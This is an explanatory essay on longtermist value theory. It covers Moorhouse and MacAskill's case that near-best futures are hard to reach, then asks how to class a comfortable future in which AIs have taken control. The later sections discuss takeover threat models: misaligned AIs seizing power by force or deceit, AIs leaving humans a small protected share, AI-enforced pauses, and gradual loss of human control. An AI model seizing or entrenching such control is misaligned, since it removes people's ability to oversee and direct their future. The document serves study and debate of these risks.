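A best feasible future is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go, using the probabilities a very well-informed observer would assign, as in Forethought's definition of stability. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, slightly below the 95% that Soares and Bensinger require for their top bin. A future with at least 50% is mostly great, which means it is at least as good as a 50-50 chance of a best feasible future or extinction.

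Nothing special happens at either threshold. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

A gamble makes these standards easier to grasp. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the argument, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) compare a guaranteed Abundant Liberal World with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed world, which would make it worth more than 0.1, but they think this intuition is wrong. That doesn't commit them to taking the gamble, since someone can think it has the better expected outcome and still believe it's wrong to risk everyone's lives on it.

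Defining the zero point as extinction is also too vague. Forum user OscarD pointed out that humanity could die out violently or fade away over a billion pleasant years, and these are clearly not equally good. MacAskill agreed that the definition should have specified near-term extinction, and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would need a very specific description.

### Moral views that don't fit the scale

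A moral view must satisfy four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice to give every future a number in this way. Each condition concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
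- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third never changes which of them is better.

Someone who thinks that a contemplative civilisation and an adventurous one are incomparable rejects completeness. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could make up for a single case of torture rejects continuity, because even the slightest risk of torture would make a gamble worse than a modest life without that risk. Others deny that any outcome can be better than another from an impartial point of view.

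In the *Better Futures* series, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leaves the views it excludes for further work. The scale can still accommodate people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, as long as they can rank outcomes.

### How a wonderful world could miss most of its value

Many people would say the Abundant Liberal World is good enough to count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude "easygoing liberalism". They reply that such a world could still have a flaw that removes most of its value, and that its people might never notice it.

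They point out that this has happened before. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Other moral views see other catastrophes today, such as over 70 million abortions a year, the destruction of species or the decline of faith. These views can't all be right, but together they suggest that a society can easily be comfortable with something terrible.

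Population size is one possible flaw. Philosophers disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes, and three of the main approaches are these:

- On the **total view**, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.
- On **critical-level views**, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value.
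- On **variable-value views**, value depends on both total and average wellbeing. In the simplest version, it is average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly.

Suppose the same resources could support either the Abundant Liberal World's 100 billion people, with a wellbeing of 100 each, or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each.

| | 100 billion people at 100 | 10 trillion people at 5 |
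|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 10 | 9 trillion | −50 trillion |
| Variable-value view, if both populations are so large that size hardly matters | 100 | 5 |

On the total view, the Abundant Liberal World is only a fifth as valuable as the larger population, so it can't be mostly great. On the critical-level view, the larger population is far worse than extinction. Either choice would therefore be an enormous mistake on at least one of these views. Nobody would complain if the population were too small, because the missing people would never exist.

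The length of lives raises a similar problem. A society might run each of a vast number of digital minds for a single task and then shut it down. Even if these minds were always happy, each life might contain too little wellbeing to reach the critical level, and the society would then have negative value.

A future could be flawed just because of how it treats digital minds, which would probably far outnumber biological people. If people owned digital minds like software, those minds might be much worse off than they could have been, or owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. But if digital minds could vote and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon control almost everything. On views that give special importance to human values, this could mean losing nearly everything that matters.

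People in the Abundant Liberal World would also have to decide who gets the rest of the universe. If the first to arrive can keep whatever they claim, the few people quickest to grab resources may own nearly all that will ever be available. Equal shares would avoid this, but many would go to people who have no use for a galaxy or would waste it. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space untouched, which on other views would waste almost everything. Whatever people decide, their lives could go on much as before, so they would have little reason to notice a mistake.

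An unjustified preference for the present could lose just as much value. Suppose a society values each year 2% less than the one before. It would then value everything after the next 500 years, however long civilisation lasts, less than one extra day as good as today. If later years matter just as much, the society could give up nearly all the value of the future and believe it had made a good trade.

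Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention too much uniformity, too much inequality, bans on the most valuable goods, mistaken theories of wellbeing, and mistakes about infinite value. They don't claim to know the right answers, but they think that for many of these questions no choice is safe on most reasonable moral views.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest assessing a future by multiplying the factors that make it good, rather than adding them, because one flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each independent of the others and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

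Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of a future with N factors is (1/2)ᴺ. With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.031. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this example, but their own definition puts it at the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64.

The model also implies a figure for how rare mostly-great futures are. With five factors, the chance that a future is worth more than *x* is

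1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*.

If the top value is 0.48, a mostly-great future has to reach 0.24. In that case *t* is 1.427, the bracketed expression is 4.103, and 0.24 × 4.103 is 0.985, so about 1.5% of futures qualify. If the top value is 0.64, the threshold is 0.32, *t* is 1.139 and the bracketed expression is 3.105, so about 0.6% qualify. Only about one future in 3,800 is near-best by the second standard.

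A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors only just counts as mostly great, because the scores are multiplied and 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. A future that is perfect on four factors but scores 0.3 on the fifth does not qualify.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows the share of mostly-great futures under different assumptions, with the top value always at the 99.99th percentile.

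| Version of the model | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Five independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.6% |
| Two factors instead of five | 16% |
| Ten factors instead of five | 0.08% |
| Five factors that always have the same value as each other | 13% |
| Five independent factors, each the best of three uniform draws (average 0.75) | 11% |
| Five independent factors, each the best of nine uniform draws (average 0.9) | 80% |
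| Five independent uniform factors, averaged instead of multiplied | 62% |

The factors are probably not independent. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about population ethics, and a careless one may get both wrong. Moorhouse made a related point in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, saying that if the factors became more correlated, the expected value of the future could rise a lot even if no single factor improved on average. With perfect correlation, the average value in the five-factor model rises from about 0.03 to 0.17.

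The assumption that each factor is uniformly distributed matters even more. Under this assumption, a society is no more likely to get a question right than wrong, although wealth, education and better advice might improve its chances on every question at once. If each factor averages 0.9, most futures are mostly great, even though the model still multiplies the factors. The factors could also be much lower than a uniform distribution implies, because nearly all possible answers to a question might be almost worthless. The model excludes futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative.

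The case for multiplying the factors rests partly on a comparison with individual lives. Someone with good health, money and friends who suffers from severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to people for whom everything goes well. This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the model makes. Such a person has lost a great deal, but few people would say that depression makes everything else in their life worthless, as multiplying by a score near zero implies.

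### Fussy and easygoing views

A model with arbitrary factors can only illustrate the problem, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine moral views directly. They call a view fussy if very few likely futures would be mostly great according to it, and easygoing if many would. As a rough cut-off, they suggest that a view is fussy if less than 1% of futures would be mostly great, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. By this standard, the five-factor model is fussy if the top is at the 99.99th percentile. If the top is at the 99.9th, 1.5% of futures are mostly great, which is slightly too many for the model to count as fussy.

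On linear views, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, five times Nesov's figure. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To be mostly great, a civilisation would need at least half of the galaxies, or of whatever resources matter.

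To come close to the best future, a civilisation would also have to use its matter and energy in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best use of a given amount of matter and energy to be far better than nearly all others. That use might be a civilisation the size of a planet, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. If most uses are less than half as good as the best one, even a civilisation that fills the universe with happy, free people will achieve less than 50% of the value of the best future.

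The evidence for such large differences is suggestive at best. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But intensity isn't the same as value, and people may be poor at comparing their own memories. The argument relies more on the huge number of things an advanced civilisation could build, almost none of which anyone has tried.

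On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than the certainty of the Abundant Liberal World. A best feasible future is worth 20 billion ideal galaxies, so the gamble is worth 200,000 ideal galaxies in expectation. This unattractive consequence is a reason to think there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the view is probably still fussy. The universe may be far larger than the part we can see, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose there are a million, each as large as ours could become. If humanity uses half of its resources well, the total rises from 1,000,000 to 1,000,000.5, and using the other half well raises it to 1,000,001. On any smooth curve, these two steps are almost equally valuable, so half of the resources still produce about half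 of the value that humanity can add, just as on a linear view. This argument depends on there being many other civilisations, which nobody has confirmed.

An easygoing view therefore needs to put the limit on the difference humanity makes. A technical problem with such views is that they can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. If humanity's contribution does have a low limit, whether the view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad.

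One way is to apply the limit to goods and bads separately and then subtract. Let *g* be the number of star systems full of flourishing and *b* the number full of suffering, and suppose the future's value is *g*/(1 + *g*) − *b*/(1 + *b*). A single flourishing star system is then worth 0.5, so the Abundant Liberal World is mostly great. A civilisation that fills all 10²² reachable star systems with flourishing gets almost 1. But the value falls to 0.5 if one of those systems is full of suffering instead, and to about 0.33 with two and 0.09 with ten. On this view, ten bad star systems are enough to make a civilisation fail, even if all the others are flourishing.

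The other way is to subtract first and apply the limit to the result, which gives (*g* − *b*)/(1 + *g* − *b*). Ten bad star systems then make practically no difference, so the view is easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it makes tiny changes far too important. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, the total would be 0, the same as extinction. Adding one Abundant Liberal World around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great.

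In August 2025, OscarD proposed a view that avoids this jump. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, except for outcomes worse than nothing. Adding one happy star system to a universe with so much suffering would hardly change the average. MacAskill agreed that this solved the problem and said it was a version of a variable-value view that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed. But the view still has to apply only to humanity's contribution, and it makes the value of each region depend on what happens elsewhere. It also probably makes near-term extinction look very good, as views tend to do when they limit how good the future can be but not how bad. OscarD accepted these weaknesses and thought a linear view more likely anyway.

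In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse is less dismissive of easygoing views. Someone might care mainly about their own part of the universe and want only that the rest avoid anything morally repugnant. Someone else might want things that other groups could easily provide. Both could expect a great future without controlling much of it, and Moorhouse thinks such positions are "not totally doomed".

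A more basic objection is that nobody can score futures this way. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises a related theory of MacAskill's, saturationism, which treats all possible kinds of experience as a map that someone could measure and score. Cosmos Institute thinks that value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that no planner could gather this knowledge in one place. If so, a best feasible future might be one in which nobody tries to calculate which future is best. But this wouldn't make every free society equally good, because the Abundant Liberal World could still give digital minds no chance to work out for themselves what is worth caring about.

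### If nobody knows which view is right

Most people are unsure which of these moral views is correct, and the obvious response is to average them. Suppose someone gives equal weight to each of three views, one linear view on which the Abundant Liberal World is worth 0.0001 and two easygoing bounded views on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so the Abundant Liberal World narrowly counts as mostly great.

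This assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three views, because each view sets it at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had believed. Someone using this method would then have had to give linear views less than a billionth of their earlier weight in decisions about familiar things, which seems absurd.

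They think more plausible methods make the gap larger on the linear view. If the gap were 1,000 times as large, the same average would put the Abundant Liberal World at about 0.002 instead of 0.53. But they don't think anyone knows how to make such comparisons properly. For example, a cautious option might have a 90% chance of the Abundant Liberal World, while a bold one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The bold option is much worse than extinction under one method and far better than the cautious option under another.

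### Will people aim for the target?

Even if only a tiny fraction of possible futures are mostly great, humanity could still be likely to reach one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to aircraft. Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

People might reach a great future if most of them came to agree on what is good and wanted to bring it about. People already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot, in any direction, will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles they may end up very far apart. Similarly, superintelligent advisers could help people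 take their moral thinking much further, and their views could end up very far apart as a result.

Whether people with different starting points would come to agree depends partly on the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, careful thinkers might all discover them. But the facts could be so strange that people would not want to act on them, or would avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people would agree. Even two utilitarians who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, and there are so many possible experiences that they might be very unlikely to choose the same ones independently.

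Wealth could help, because people who can buy everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on others. There is little sign of this so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

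MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade, which would require only some people to care about what is best. If most people wanted the Abundant Liberal World and a small group were total utilitarians, the majority could have the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy, giving each group almost everything it wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, if some people cared only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

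Two groups with linear views gain much less from trade, since each wants every galaxy for its own purpose. A utilitarian group that got 10% of the galaxies would achieve about 10% of what it wanted. That is still far from worthless, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the idea that likely futures are all either extremely good or worth comparatively little.

Bargaining also allows a group to threaten to create suffering unless others give it resources, and the group might sometimes carry out the threat. Suppose carrying out such threats used 1% of all resources. If suffering counts as much as happiness, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. But if suffering counts 100 times as much, the 1% outweighs the other 99%, and the future is worse than extinction. If power is concentrated instead, the small ruling group may include nobody with the right values for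 others to trade with.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments later led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and he settled on 5–10% after looking at them in more depth.

### Quality and survival

MacAskill uses similar numbers to compare two ways of improving the long-run future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, and the future is worth 0.1 on average if it does. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would instead raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing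 all risk to survival.

In general, if *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the value of the future given survival, the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)].

If survival is 95% likely and surviving futures are worth 0.05 on average, the ratio is 361. With 99% and 0.01, it is 9,801. But if survival is 80% likely and surviving futures are worth 0.8 on average, as they might be on an easygoing view, the ratio is 1. The case for working on quality therefore depends heavily on whether easygoing views are wrong.

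The ratio measures only the size of each problem. MacAskill thinks the quality of the future is probably harder to improve than the chance of survival, and goes no further than saying that the two deserve broadly similar priority. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, was more strongly persuaded of the case for improving quality.

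Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied in August 2025 that if value is so fragile, most improvements will achieve little, because a society with many factors to get right will still get most of them wrong after someone fixes one. Shulman would rather protect worlds that are on course to get things right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims, than raise the value of a hopeless future from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth.

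MacAskill answered that Shulman would be right if there were 100 factors but perhaps not if there were five. In the product model, the starting point matters too. If all five factors are at 0.5, perfecting one raises the future's value from 0.03 to 0.06, about a tenth of the top value of 0.64. If the other four are at 0.9, the same improvement raises the future's value from 0.33, about half of the top value, to 0.66, slightly above it.

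Other readers questioned whether people should aim for the best at all. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one reader thought the answers made no practical difference yet. The reader said people should solve alignment and make sure that someone well-intentioned controls the resulting AI, and humanity could then take its time over moral philosophy. This plan works only if whoever controls the AI waits and nothing important becomes permanent in the meantime.

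Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a small, distant island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that most plausible moral views are fussy, but preferred to compare society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The reader concluded that if the ship will probably miss the island, its crew might do better to improve the ship and look for a very good region that they can reach and stay in. MacAskill's own goal is closer to this than the island comparison suggests, because he wants society to aim for viatopia, a waystation that would also leave the final destination open.

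## How should a comfortable future without human control be classed?

A society in viatopia has yet to choose its destination, whereas in the Protected Minority AIs have made that choice and humans can never change it. People there are safe, healthy and rich, but they live in what writers on AI risk call permanent disempowerment: humanity survives but never again controls its long-run course or more than a small share of resources.

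An AI takeover would not necessarily lead to the Protected Minority. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that most of the debate has been about whether AI systems might seize vast power, and that a further argument is needed to show that humans would lose theirs as a result. That outcome also depends on AIs treating humans well once nothing forces them to.

### Why AIs might look after people

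Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that AIs would need very few of their resources to treat humans well. A superintelligence could invent any technology it needed, so in the long run only matter, energy and time would limit it. Once it had decided to leave some matter to humans, it could run their society about as well as physics allows with almost no extra resources, because it would already know how to cure every disease and manage every city.

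Nesov doesn't think farmed animals are a good guide to how AIs would treat people. Farmers want something from their animals, and the suffering is a side effect of getting it cheaply. Conquerors exploited the people they defeated for similar reasons. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would not have this motive for keeping people in bad conditions.

AIs would still need some reason to keep humans at all. Nesov compares the regard they would need to how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people presumably wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if preventing it were safe and took very few resources. AIs might acquire a similar attitude from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that only partly worked. They would also have to stop this attitude from fading in their distant successors.

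Nesov thinks early AGIs might make such a future more likely by delaying superintelligence. If they found it too hard to align a superintelligence with anyone, including themselves, they might enforce a pause that lasted decades. The superintelligence they eventually built would then probably share the values of AIs that had learned from humans. A commenter thinks this is unlikely because it assumes that AIs, like many humans, would be committed to their current values and would not prefer those of smarter successors.

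The people of the Protected Minority would mainly lose the chance to grow. A mind needs matter to compute with, so someone who wanted to become as capable as the leading AIs would eventually run out of it. As stars burn out and black holes evaporate, a civilisation with a small share of resources would also have to shrink or end sooner than one with more. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov says a good future must give biological humans the freedom and resources to become more than human, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A future in which AIs let people become more powerful but keep them in "purely ornamental roles" doesn't meet this standard.

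Nesov tentatively gives a 2% chance that humanity will get a significant part of the cosmic endowment, a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a future seriously at odds with what people would want on reflection. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment with a good quality of life.

### How much would AIs have to care?

There seems to be a wide range between AIs letting humans die out and sharing power with them, which weakens the objection that this arrangement is very fragile. If there are about 4 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, keeping everyone alive around a single star would take about 1 part in 4 × 10²⁰ of the universe's resources, and anything up to, say, 1% would still leave humans with little power. AIs could therefore devote 4 billion billion times more resources to humans than survival requires and still not share much power.

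But this leaves open how likely AIs are to fall within that range. If they don't care about humans at all, it makes no difference how few resources it would take to support them. Nesov accepts that his argument fails unless AIs have some minimal regard for humans.

AIs might also have to give up much more at first for humanity to survive. They would start out on Earth, where people need the land, the sunlight and a liveable climate. One commenter worried that AIs might find it most efficient to turn the whole biosphere into computers. AIs would also have a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Nesov estimates that they would lose about one galaxy every few years, so delaying their expansion by that long to spare Earth could lose them as much as giving humanity an entire galaxy.

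Nesov suggests that AIs might avoid this burden by scanning everyone's minds and rebuilding people later. AIs willing to devote even fewer resources to humans might let everyone alive today die and eventually recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would still preserve what Nesov calls the future of humanity.

Humans have often treated weaker groups badly, which is another reason for doubt. A commenter cited Indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why AIs trained on human data would be any better. The commenter also repeated an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light Earth would mean giving up about the same share of their wealth as a billionaire gives up by donating a few dollars. But billionaires don't give a few dollars to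 everyone who could use them.

Another commenter replied that people do spend something on endangered species and historical relics, and that the same fraction of the AIs' resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. Nesov added that humanity as a whole would stand out more to an AI than one stranger does to a billionaire. The sceptic had already mentioned that Jeff Bezos paid to recover Apollo rocket engines from the seabed, but pointed out that whoever does the preserving decides what to preserve, and that AIs might decide it was enough to store scans of people's brains.

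Conquered peoples and wild species have often suffered because they occupied land that someone else wanted. This precedent is most worrying for the early period, when the AIs would still be mostly on Earth and humans would be in the same position. It would apply much less once the AIs had billions of galaxies to use.

Humans might also survive because fighting them would be wasteful. Matthew Barnett made this argument in the comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. In economists' standard models, wanting different things isn't enough to make two sides fight. War uses up resources and is risky, so rational parties who can communicate usually do better by making a deal, even if one is much stronger.

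Wei Dai replied that economists still don't agree on why humans fight wars, and gave an example of how a deal could fail. Suppose the AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning a war, while the humans think their own chance is 50%. If each side insists on at least what it expects from fighting, together they demand 149% of the resources. A deal could then satisfy both sides only if war would destroy about a third of the resources or more. Dai also doubted that humans could trust a deal, since the AIs would keep getting stronger and could take everything later. In Dai's view, people who consume a lot and produce little are easy targets, as landlords were after communist revolutions.

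### What one galaxy out of 4 billion is worth

Suppose the AIs keep their promises and leave humanity one galaxy. If about 4 billion galaxies are reachable, humanity's share is one in 4 billion. That would still be enormous wealth by today's standards, since a galaxy with 100 billion stars would provide about 12 stars for each person now alive.

Let's assume for now that whatever the AIs do with the other galaxies has no value, good or bad. If value is proportional to resources, the Protected Minority is worth at most 0.00000000025 on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Any chance above 1 in 4 billion of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the Protected Minority. Settling into the Protected Minority would therefore be an existential catastrophe unless humanity's prospects were already almost worthless.

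The result is very different if value levels off at a modest scale. Under the earlier formula, in which *n* flourishing star systems are worth *n*/(1 + *n*), a galaxy of 100 billion such systems is worth 0.99999999999. On this view, humanity loses almost nothing by giving up the other galaxies, although its defenders could still subtract something for the loss of control.

Someone who cares only about people alive today would judge this future by what happens to them. They might get excellent health and extremely long lives, which would be far better than anything they could expect without advanced AI. Their share of the universe would matter only if they lived long enough, or wanted to grow enough, to use up 12 stars each. But if the AIs let everyone die and recreated humanity later, that would be a disaster on this view and make almost no difference on the other two.

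These views also lead to different priorities. Starting from Nesov's probabilities, we can compare two improvements. The first moves the entire 20% probability of extinction to the Protected Minority. The second moves one percentage point from the Protected Minority to a best feasible future.

| View | Value of the Protected Minority | Gain from replacing extinction | Gain from the extra 1% chance of the best |
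|---|---|---|---|
| Value is proportional to resources | 0.00000000025 | 0.00000000005 | 0.01 |
| Value levels off at a modest scale | Almost 1 | Almost 0.2 | Almost 0 |
| Only people alive today count | Close to 1 if they survive and have all they want | Close to 0.2 | Small |

On the first view, the extra 1% chance of the best future is worth 200 million times as much as eliminating the risk of extinction. On the others, preventing extinction matters far more.

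They also disagree about waiting. Nesov points out that humanity could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years and still get far more than AIs would be likely to leave it. If one galaxy becomes unreachable every few years, humanity would lose only a few hundred galaxies by waiting that long, or roughly one ten-millionth of the total. If value is proportional to resources, the delay would be well worth it for even slightly better odds of keeping control. Someone who cares only about people alive today would probably reject it, because most or all of them would die before the benefits arrived.

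### If the AIs' own lives have value

The AIs in the Protected Minority might be conscious and have wonderful lives. Let *q* be the average value of a galaxy that AIs run, compared with the best possible use of that galaxy. If humans use their one galaxy perfectly and value is proportional to resources, the whole future is worth

(1 + 3,999,999,999*q*) / 4,000,000,000,

which is almost exactly *q*.

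If *q* is 0.6, this future is mostly great. If *q* is only 0.01, the future misses 99% of its potential value, but the AIs still contribute 40 million times as much as the humans do. If *q* is even slightly negative, for instance because AIs create large numbers of suffering minds as workers, the future is worse than extinction however happy the humans are. On this view, human comfort is almost no evidence that such a future is good.

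Moral views differ on what would make *q* high. Yudkowsky, despite his fears about AI, has said he would value a future full of conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, whether or not they resemble humans. Someone who shares this view would want to know whether the AIs were conscious, whether there were many of them or only one, and whether they kept learning and sought varied experiences or just stimulated their own reward systems forever.

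Some people are more relaxed about AIs inheriting the universe. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them our "mind children" and argued that competition would eventually push human and machine minds towards the same efficient forms, so minds would not keep their human form for long in any case. On Dan Faggella's "worthy successor" view, a great future could also belong to beings very different from us, but an AI that filled space with unconscious machinery would not be a worthy successor.

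The AIs look after humans, which is weak evidence that their own civilisation is valuable. If they learned to care about humans from human culture, they may also have learned to value friendship, curiosity and play. But they could protect humans while using the rest of the universe for something no human would value, just as people might protect intelligent octopuses without wanting to live like them.

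Whether the AIs count as humanity's descendants also affects the classification. Nesov's "future of humanity" includes every mind that develops out of modern civilisation, even if it was never human, but excludes alien AIs that humanity would not endorse after properly understanding them. A world in which AIs hold 99% of the galaxies could therefore be permanent disempowerment if the AIs are alien in this sense, or a great success if they are descendants people would willingly have chosen.

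A valuable AI civilisation would not make up for everything humans had lost. The happiness of AIs in distant galaxies would do nothing for people alive today, so it would matter little to someone who cares mainly about them. Someone who thinks a great future must preserve recognisably human values might also give *q* a very low score even if the AIs were happy. And if the AIs took control by force or deceit, some people would count that against the whole future, however good the result.

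### Does it count as doom?

Dung argues that by 2100 humans will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity, that incentives will lead them to build it, and that some of it will be misaligned and try to take power. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could mean two very different things. Humans could have less than 1% of the world's income but be rich and well treated, or they could live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thought the first was acceptable and more or less the default outcome, while the second was much worse and less likely.

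Dung replied that he had mainly meant permanent oppression or extinction, although he considered both of Barnett's outcomes significant. The ambiguity affects only one step of his argument, the claim that misaligned AIs would try to disempower humanity. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with humans could accept that step for Barnett's first meaning and reject it for the second. Dung's argument would then give reason to expect something like the Protected Minority, but would not show that it was bad.

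Barnett also questioned how much control humans have to lose. Civilisation has never had much central control over its values, and cultural change would probably make future values very different from ours even if people solved AI alignment. This weakens the contrast between the Protected Minority and an ordinary human future but doesn't remove it, because although medieval Europeans could not choose their descendants' values, those descendants still had the power to make their own decisions.

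The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano avoids some of this confusion by giving separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and an irreversibly worse future. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out the estimates he gave in 2023:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AIs that humans build; 7% from smarter AIs that those AIs build |
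| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover; 9% from mass death without takeover; 15% in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

More than half of the 46% comes from futures in which most people survive the first ten years. Christiano includes every takeover in that total, so he counts a takeover as an irreversible loss even if people live through it. He assigns about 11% to takeovers that don't kill most people within ten years, a group that would probably include the Protected Minority. A reader who finds that outcome acceptable could therefore subtract up to 11 percentage points from Christiano's total. He describes these numbers as rough guesses that change from day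 to day, so the breakdown is more useful than the exact figures.

Nesov also lists permanent disempowerment separately from extinction, partly so that someone can accept the arguments that humanity will lose control and still deny that it will go extinct. Keeping the two apart prevents people who want superintelligence for its own sake from using the promise of abundance to avoid the question of who will be in control.

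### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need people to spread them, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could make people unnecessary in all of these roles.

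About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms that replaced their workers with cheaper and better AI would outcompete those that didn't, but people would lose the wages that give them influence over what the economy produces. AIs might also make a growing share of investment and hiring decisions, too quickly for anyone to check.

Governments might then have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their people and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could likewise depend less on its citizens, and AI police would never refuse an order to stop a protest.

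Culture could become harmful in a new way if AIs could spread it without human help. In the past, an ideology that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. An ideology that didn't need people to spread it could survive however much it harmed them.

These problems would be hard to fix one at a time. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone a generous income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that "gradual" could mean only a few years, which would leave little time to try again.

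Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose humans and AIs start with equal incomes, and human income then grows by 2% a year while AI income doubles every year. After 30 years, people are 81% richer, but they receive less than 2 billionths of all income. This would feel like prosperity, but Kulveit and colleagues would call it "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own goals.

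They see a parallel in Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal within much larger states. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while having little effect on where civilisation goes.

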